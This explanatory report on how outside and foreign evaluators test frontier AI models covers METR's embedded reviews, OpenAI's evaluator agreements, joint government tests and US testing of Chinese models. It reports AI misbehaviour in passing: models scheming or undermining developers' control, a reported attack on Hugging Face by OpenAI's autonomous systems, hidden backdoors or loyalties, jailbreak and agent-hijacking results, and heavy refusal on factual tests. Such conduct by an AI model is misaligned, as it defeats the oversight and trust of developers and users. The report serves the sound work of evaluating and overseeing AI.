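The difference matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On Cotra's reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. In documents for its stock-market listing that same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

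METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A developer that sets its own limit has an obvious reason to describe a borderline figure as under it. Black-box testing could not have revealed the gap between the two versions, because the gap was in the company's documents.

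### What the redactions removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and used that right to publish a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

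Readers therefore know what METR concluded and what kinds of evidence they are missing, but they can't judge whether that evidence supports the conclusion. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together, so another expert might well have read it differently. For instance, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details of bottlenecks are among the things Anthropic removed.

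Even so, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's findings led many readers to expect very powerful AI sooner. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) Those readers relied largely on METR's reputation.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable safety concern, since a report warning that AI research is accelerating should not help more companies accelerate. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information without anyone else's agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed only information that could speed up others. METR does know, though according to Bot Mutiny, it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

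METR had been more comfortable with redactions a year earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged them justified on balance (METR, 2025). The two reviews covered different subjects, so the change doesn't prove that Anthropic became more secretive. A simpler explanation is that evaluators with deeper access see more of what a company wants to hide, so they can publish less of their best evidence. If so, deeper access raises the discovery probability but makes the verdict harder for the public to check.

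A joint lab could give the governments of B and C the full findings under secrecy rules, and give their citizens a redacted version. B may have AI companies of its own, so A might still worry, as Anthropic did, about helping a competitor. A could propose redactions to the governments' version, but a panel on which A had no majority should decide on them, so that A wouldn't have the unilateral right to redact that Anthropic had.

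### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Notable terms |
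|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; nothing published about internal-only models |
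| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internal activity | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI offers outside evaluators fairly generous access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that they can get checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. But each team has a narrow subject, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

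Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published its terms in unusual detail. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A is likely to insist on vetting B's evaluators too, and publishing refusals would at least discourage A from turning down awkward requests.

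Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its findings are meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Company auditors are not allowed to design the systems they audit, and by that standard, helping to improve OpenAI's models would disqualify Goodfire from later certifying them. The work could still be valuable, because someone has to fix the faults that the other evaluators find.

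OpenAI can ask for redactions and for delays before publication. Under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. A delay makes sense if a finding would show attackers how to defeat a safeguard that OpenAI hasn't repaired yet. But it does more harm than it would in company auditing, because a model may be obsolete within months.

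The restriction on Transluce is more serious. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. Apollo Research has argued that some of the worst dangers arise during internal use, long before release, so the public will learn least about what may be the most important models. Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has power over the company. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, whose role here resembles that of an audit committee.

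### What staff may tell an evaluator

OpenAI's most unusual rule bars Apollo Research from publishing information based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This rule protects the company against gossip and honest mistakes. The chief engineer of the 737 MAX didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, so a senior person's confident remark isn't always reliable. But the rule also makes it risky to talk. To get a worrying remark confirmed, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI what it had heard, and in a small team that might be enough to identify the speaker.

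Employees also need approval to talk freely with Apollo's team. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves certain staff in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. If Boeing had used this rule in 2015, the representative who asked about a single faulty sensor might not have been on the list, and would then have had to tell Boeing before raising the matter with an outsider.

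Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Much of what the Boeing investigation revealed came from old emails and chats, which supports her objection.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some caution is reasonable, because every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of leaks is a reason to control where evaluators read messages and what they can copy,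 but not a reason to make an employee who is worried about safety involve the company first.

In a joint lab, if someone on the training team privately shared a doubt with evaluators, the evaluators could use the records to investigate it and publish only what they found there. This would keep the useful part of OpenAI's rule.

### Two attempts at a standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions outside evaluators should work under. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A common format would help readers compare evaluations, since "independent" can describe anything from six weeks of access to selected files to a permanent desk at the company. But a standard for describing conditions can't by itself improve them, and a company could meet it by disclosing that it allowed very little.

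Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on what evaluators should do once they are inside a lab. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Under its method, the developer states specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies this method at OpenAI. One of the claims being tested is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use.

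A claim that something never happened is hard to verify. Suppose evaluators read n randomly chosen records of internal use and find no such attempt. If a share p of all records contains one, the chance of missing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives, for small p:

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

After reading 3,000 harmless records, the evaluators could be reasonably confident that fewer than one record in 1,000 contained an attempt. In a company with a million records, almost 1,000 could still contain one.

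Embedded evaluators can do better than reading records at random if the company shows them the records its own monitoring has flagged, but they then depend on that monitoring to have flagged the right ones. METR's assessment at OpenAI addresses this dependence more directly, because it will look for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

B and C should also be able to add claims to the list. If A's training team writes every claim, it might never think to include one that the model has no secret loyalty to A.

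### Is METR a real check on Anthropic?

In September, before METR had published anything from its eleven weeks, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it was not, because METR was too close to the company, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suspects that METR might have to withdraw altogether if the same rules applied. Anthropic's conditions for an independent evaluator rule out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR seems to be financially independent, since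 it has taken no payment and raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its operational independence is harder to establish, because it can't do this work without Anthropic's permission.

METR's published reviews are the best reply to the concern that an outside evaluator will soften its criticism to protect its relationship with a company. When METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk. It found serious problems with a staff survey, including a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review next to an updated one so that anyone could see what the criticism had changed.

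Even so, METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report because of other evidence, and agreed again that the risk was low when it reviewed the August report. Both verdicts may be right, but METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic in one of these reviews that a model was too dangerous to keep using. That would be a much harder test of its independence than criticising a survey.

Gyges's point about staff looks strong given the 27.5 weeks of work at Anthropic, and six people with continuing access are still very few for such a large company. But more staff would help only if they could do useful work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can repeat the analysis of redacted evidence.

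The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR can't stop a training run, demand a document or insist on staying. It can only publish, subject to Anthropic's right to redact. B's evaluators would be in much the same position, despite coming from another country, unless the treaty gave them rights that A couldn't withdraw, such as access to the building.

### The comparison with bank examiners

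Anthropic likens METR's staff to resident bank examiners. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already cited banking as a precedent in September, when he called for evaluators inside every leading AI company. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency do work on site at the largest US banks. But the law entitles them to see a bank's records, their agencies can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a report.

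Even with these powers, examiners have grown too close to banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate what had gone wrong in its supervision of banks. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with New York Fed staff. It concluded that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, which made them less thorough in looking for problems and less forceful in following up. One interviewee said they had seen this regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors.

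The New York Fed then hired more specialists. One of them, Carmen Segarra, examined Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, after about seven months, but denied that it did so because of the finding. A court dismissed her lawsuit. But her secret recordings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published in 2014, showed colleagues worrying about how forcefully to challenge the bank.

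Working inside a bank also didn't guarantee that examiners saw what they needed to see. About 110 examiners from the two regulators worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in one of its investment units lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had left the unit's risky portfolio out of routine reports to its regulator. METR's six people at Anthropic would be much less likely to notice something that nobody had mentioned.

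Beim's evidence is limited because the interviews took place after a disaster, when people look for someone to blame, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked only from their own offices. The examiners' deference might have come more from the New York Fed's culture than from sitting among bankers. But METR described a milder form of the same pressure after a pilot of only a few weeks, with no disaster to prompt it, which suggests the problem isn't peculiar to banking.

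METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it publishes its conclusions and the conditions under which it reached them. Critics can start to challenge those conclusions the same week. US rules keep bank examinations confidential, so an examiner who goes easy on a bank can escape notice for years. Publicity is therefore METR's main protection against capture, and each redaction weakens that protection.

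Evaluators from B would have the same difficulty after a few months of sharing an office and a canteen with A's training team. Rotating them would help, as it does for auditors. B could also have the evaluators in A's building collect the evidence and have colleagues at home, who had never met A's staff, interpret it. Those colleagues would miss some of the context, and A would have to let enough of the evidence leave the building for them to judge it.

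## Governments and rival companies testing models they did not build

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. Governments and companies have also tested other developers' models from outside, sometimes with the developer's help and sometimes without asking. Many of these evaluators worked in a different country from the developer, so their tests come closer to national independence than METR's work at two American companies. Some were the developer's partners and others were its rivals, and a joint lab's member states could be either.

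### Three joint tests by partner governments

An international network of government AI safety institutes held three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union's AI Office, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

| Exercise | Leads | Models | Subject | Languages |
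|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, multilingual ability | 14, in the multilingual test only |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards, hacking skills | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Unnamed | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents, hacking skills | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |

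In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean leads gave Llama the same maths problems but got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they shared code and logs to find out why. Their software extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its working. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

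Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 per cent, and this time a bug did not cause the spread. The American team had spent longer refining its instructions to the model and got the best result. If evaluators from A and B disagree about a model, the reason may be that they used different software settings or that one team tried harder.

For the February 2025 exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. Britain ran the hacking tests, including one from an internal French collection, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

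People who knew each language then checked the scores a separate AI judge had given the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. The AI judge disagreed with the reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

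Local knowledge also prevented false alarms. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers by Canadian standards and found that some prompts no longer tested for misuse. One concerned the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had already expired in Canada.

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in 23 per cent. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on between 15 and 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, and both classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

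These exercises are fairly good evidence that evaluators from other backgrounds find faults that a standard test misses. But the evaluators were useful because they knew the language, whatever country they came from. Canada supplied the reviewers for Farsi and Cantonese, and the network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member. A could get some of the same benefit by hiring Polish speakers at home.

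### Who designed the tests and who ran them

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues published an analysis of what each institute had done in these exercises. They used public documents to make 29 records, one per institute per exercise, with ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the last. Each record covers the institute's part in designing the tests, whether it ran any models, how it got access to them, and what credit it received.

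The analysis separates two kinds of authority. An institute with design authority decides what counts as harm, which tasks to set and how to score them. An institute with infrastructure authority controls the computing power, data, funding and access to models that the test needs. An institute can also have only part of the design authority. In the July exercise, for instance, Kenya wrote the ten fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system.

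In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya and Canada had no documented role in running a model in any of them. Canada is rich, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. By contrast, the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests in July 2025 that others had designed.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that those with authority over the design of an evaluation, but not over its infrastructure, were at most partially independent. They acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

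The documents have large gaps. The report on the first exercise names only its three leads, so seven of the 29 records are blank:

29 − 7 = 22 records with a documented role

Thirteen of those 22 show the institute running a model. In the other nine, it may have run one that went unmentioned, since reports tend to describe the leads' work most fully. The documents also can't show whether Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or was happy to specialise in languages.

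Adan and colleagues point out that automated scoring in July 2025 was worst in languages whose speakers had the least control over the tests. They don't claim that the lack of control caused the poor scoring, and the February exercise gives a reason to doubt it. Japanese had the most scoring errors in that exercise, at 18.9 per cent, although Japan had co-led it and run its own tests. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with error rates above 5 per cent.

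They propose letting each participant lead at least one part of an exercise, choose its measures and scoring, and run the models directly. If a joint lab let B's staff write tasks for A to run, B would be in the same position as Kenya.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), members have instead published work on methods in 2026, such as how to test a complete AI system rather than the model alone.

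### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI used the Claude models through a public interface and could read their written reasoning, but its access was still essentially black-box.

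Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. Some gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a model that seemed seriously misaligned, meaning that its aims were badly at odds with its developer's.

OpenAI's results for Claude were mixed:

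- Both Claude models scored perfectly on one test of keeping a password secret, as o3 did.
- They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- They refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time on tests for invented facts. This prevented many false statements but made the models less useful.
- Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming.

OpenAI reported some results that favoured its competitor. Claude slightly outperformed o3 when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI noticed that its automatic grader had made mistakes, and Claude matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for them. OpenAI could have ignored those mistakes if it had only wanted to embarrass a rival.

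OpenAI cautioned that the exercise could not give an exact ranking, since each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. For example, OpenAI tested Claude partly by replaying conversations that people had written to attack OpenAI's own models, and these could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. OpenAI also said the tests could not measure how often the behaviour they tested for would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic likewise did not intend its test conditions to recreate real situations, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025).

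OpenAI largely accepted Anthropic's criticism. It agreed that its models could improve on misuse and sycophancy, and said both were already research priorities. It also valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, including tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, which went beyond its usual areas of focus. This is some evidence that a second developer brings different kinds of tests as well as more tests.

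But OpenAI had little to lose by accepting the criticism. It had launched GPT-5 in early August, about three weeks before the companies published their results on 27 August, and could say that the new model had already improved. It might have argued harder if Anthropic's findings had threatened to delay the launch.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, which repeats Techzine's account, says Anthropic withdrew the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies may avoid testing each other's models because they fear regulators will treat cooperation as collusion, even if that fear has little basis. If companies from A and B did the training and testing for a joint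 lab, the member states could pass a law in advance exempting this cooperation from competition rules.

### The US government tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. The developers had already published the weights of most of these models, so CAISI could test them without asking permission. It downloaded GLM-5.2, for example, and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI therefore controlled both the design of its tests and the infrastructure they ran on, which Kenya did not when it worked with partners.

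CAISI began with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it compared with four American models on 19 sets of tests. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker to divert them from their task. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A Chinese evaluator could have tested for misleading American narratives instead.

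Later evaluations covered newer models.

| Model and developer | Date of report | Main finding | A result in the model's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Late 2025 | Only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests |
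| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Answered more sensitive biology questions than American models | Public hijacking attacks never worked on it |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Well behind the best American models at hacking | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2 |

To compare models across many tests, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model a level of ability, θ, and each task a level of difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

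**odds of success = e^(θ − δ)**

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 14 times out of 15.

DeepSeek rated its V4 model level with American models only about two months older, while CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI had built, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

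One explanation is that DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests, or that the answers had leaked into its training data. Another is that CAISI's tests happen to suit American models. CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well, but the list itself may still have been unfair.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent in October. That doesn't necessarily contradict CAISI, since models many months apart can still get nearly the same score on a test that is easy for both.

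Britain joined the United States in evaluating Kimi K3, and the two governments published their results a week after the model's release, shortly before its weights were due out. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The estimate of its overall hacking ability is rather uncertain because it rests on a single set of 41 tasks.

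### When the evaluator gains from a bad result

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI and so has a clear interest in finding fault with Chinese models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, he declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

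Congress adds to the pressure. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei telecoms equipment and recommended building an American alternative. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways Chinese models differ, which gives politicians who believe it a reason to discount good results while still accepting bad ones.

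Chinese commentators have made the opposite complaint about American reports. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published on the Chinese news site Huxiu, includes a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. In their introduction, the editors describe the report's "security threats" as a means of lobbying the US government to suppress China. The same objection would apply to CAISI, though the editors were not writing about it.

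An evaluator's motive affects how much its finding should count, but doesn't prove the finding wrong. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious fault. A neutral evaluator reports a fault in 80 per cent of the faulty models and 5 per cent of the sound ones, so 64 per cent of its fault reports are correct. An evaluator who gains from bad results reports a fault in 95 per cent of the faulty models and 50 per cent of the sound ones, so only about 17 per cent of its fault reports are correct.

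| | Neutral evaluator | Evaluator who gains from bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a fault that are correct | 80 of 125 (64%) | 95 of 545 (17%) |
| Models passed as sound that are faulty | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 5 of 455 (1.1%) |

A bad result from the biased evaluator is much weaker evidence than one from the neutral evaluator, but a good result is slightly stronger evidence. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted public hijacking attacks is therefore especially believable. By the same reasoning, A's own staff are most convincing when they report a fault in A's model.

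CAISI also took steps that make deliberate unfairness less likely. For GLM-5.2, it used the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also used Z.ai's prompt for maths problems, and the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

The comparison of safeguards in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) looks uneven. CAISI tested American models as the public gets them, including any extra filters around the model, but tested GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights rather than through Z.ai's own service. CAISI acknowledges that the service might have given different results. Testing the weights is realistic for people who run the model themselves, but may be unfair to Z.ai's finished product.

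Outsiders with enough computing power could repeat much of the GLM-5.2 report's work on ability, because eight of the nine sets of tests it uses are public. They could not exactly repeat the PortBench results. A Chinese developer would most want to check the findings on safeguards and hijacking, but outsiders could not repeat most of these because CAISI keeps its hijacking test and its collections of malicious hacking and biology questions private.

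CAISI has good reasons to keep its tests secret, since developers could train a model to pass published tests and some of the biology questions may themselves be dangerous. A joint lab would face the same problem whenever B kept a test secret from A. B could let evaluators from C run the test, so that A would not have to rely on B's word alone.

### Where the tested party accepted the finding

Partner evaluators readily accepted corrections from each other. Singapore changed its maths score after comparing code and logs with Britain and the United States. This is less impressive than a developer accepting criticism, because Singapore had not built the model and had nothing to lose. The February 2025 report named the two models but did not identify which results belonged to which, so Mistral and Google had no specific finding to accept or dispute.

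OpenAI's response to Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer accepting an outside evaluator's criticism. Both companies are American, though, so the criticism did not come from a foreign evaluator. They had also agreed to the exercise and were testing each other's models at the same time, which gave both a reason to be fair and perhaps lenient.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are not known to have accepted CAISI's findings in any comparable way, and CAISI can't make them respond. Foreign aviation authorities could keep the 737 MAX out of their airspace until Boeing made changes, but CAISI can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Embedded evaluators can at least discuss a finding with the developer's staff before publishing it.

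These cases don't show that rivalry itself prevents acceptance. The partners shared their logs and had little at stake, while the Chinese developers had a lot at stake and could not see some of the tests. A joint lab can't do much about the stakes, but it can decide what evaluators share. B's team could give A the full record of each failure, including the prompt and settings, so A's engineers could reproduce it, and keep secret only the questions it still planned to use.

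## Dividing training and testing among member states: a worked example

Suppose again that A's staff train the lab's model and that A, B and C all want to use it. The lab could staff its evaluation team in at least five ways.

| Evaluation team | Discovery | Reporting | Secrecy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team from A | High, because they know A's methods | Weakest, especially for faults that would embarrass A | Nothing leaves A | Shortest |
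| Staff from B and C | Low with black-box access, fairly high with deep access | Strong, with some risk of false alarms | A's methods are exposed to two governments | Long at first, while A vets them and they learn the system |
| Mixed team | High if A's members share what they know | Strong if each member can report alone | Exposed, but A's members can keep watch | Moderate, with time lost to disputes |
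| Permanent staff answerable to the lab's council | Rises with each model they test | Depends on who controls the council | Exposed to a small, stable group | Long to set up, short afterwards |
| Outside body | Limited by its access | Strong if it has other clients | Exposed to the most nationalities | A new negotiation over access each time |

A separate team from A could start testing immediately. But if A's government had ordered a backdoor, it could also order the testers to overlook it, so B and C would have to trust A for the result.

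Staff from B and C would have no such orders to follow. Using evaluators from two states also gives some protection against false alarms, because B would find it hard to invent a fault while C's evaluators were working on the same tests. However, A would have to give employees of two other governments access to its most sensitive work.

In a mixed team, A's members could tell their colleagues which parts of the training had gone badly, and would quickly notice if someone had misread a log. They could also warn the training team about upcoming tests, so B's and C's members should keep some tests secret from them.

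Permanent staff would resemble international civil servants, in that their promotion would depend on the council and not on any one government. This helps only if A doesn't control the council. Some will also expect to return to government jobs at home, so A would still want to vet them.

An outside body may be more useful for repeating disputed tests than for the main evaluation, because A would probably give it the least access.

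A lab that plans only one or two models would struggle to justify the cost of a permanent staff. For the first model, a mixed team is probably the most practical choice, because B's and C's evaluators could learn from A's as they worked. The lab could later hire the best evaluators permanently.

### How much must foreign evaluators find?

The answer depends on how candid A's own team is. All the numbers in this example are invented. By the formula adapted from DeAngelo, an in-house team from A that finds 80 per cent of faults and reports half of those brings 40 per cent to light. A foreign team that reports 95 per cent of what it finds does better only if its discovery probability is above:

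0.40 ÷ 0.95 = 0.42

Whether it can find that many faults depends on its access. "Deep access" here means white-box and development access together.

| Team | Discovery probability | Reporting probability | Chance that a fault comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's staff | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Foreign team, black-box access | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Foreign team, deep access | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |

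If the lab replaced A's team with foreigners who had only black-box access, the new team would find about 29 faults in 100 instead of 40. With deep access, it would find about 67.

The most doubtful assumption is that A's staff report half of what they find. If everything else stays the same, the reporting probability at which A's staff would do exactly as well as the foreign team is:

- against black-box access: 0.285 ÷ 0.8 = 0.36
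- against deep access: 0.665 ÷ 0.8 = 0.83

If A's staff report less than 36 per cent of the faults they find, foreign testers do better even with only a chat window. If A's staff report more than 83 per cent, they do better than foreign testers with deep access. Between those figures, which team does better depends on how much access the foreign testers have.

An average can also hide poor performance on the most serious faults. A's staff might readily report minor faults but report only one in five of those serious enough to stop a release. Their score for serious faults would then be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is worse than the black-box team's 0.285.

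The lab could also use both teams. If their successes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them brings a fault to light is:

- A's staff and a black-box team: 1 − (0.60 × 0.715) = 0.57
- A's staff and a deep-access team: 1 − (0.60 × 0.335) = 0.80

These figures are optimistic because real teams tend to miss some of the same faults. Still, even the weaker foreign team finds some faults that A's team misses, so the lab should keep A's testers when it brings in evaluators from B and C.

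### Studying a model without taking it away

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside evaluators still have black-box access, though such access can include more than a chat window. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could use the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), and the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published.

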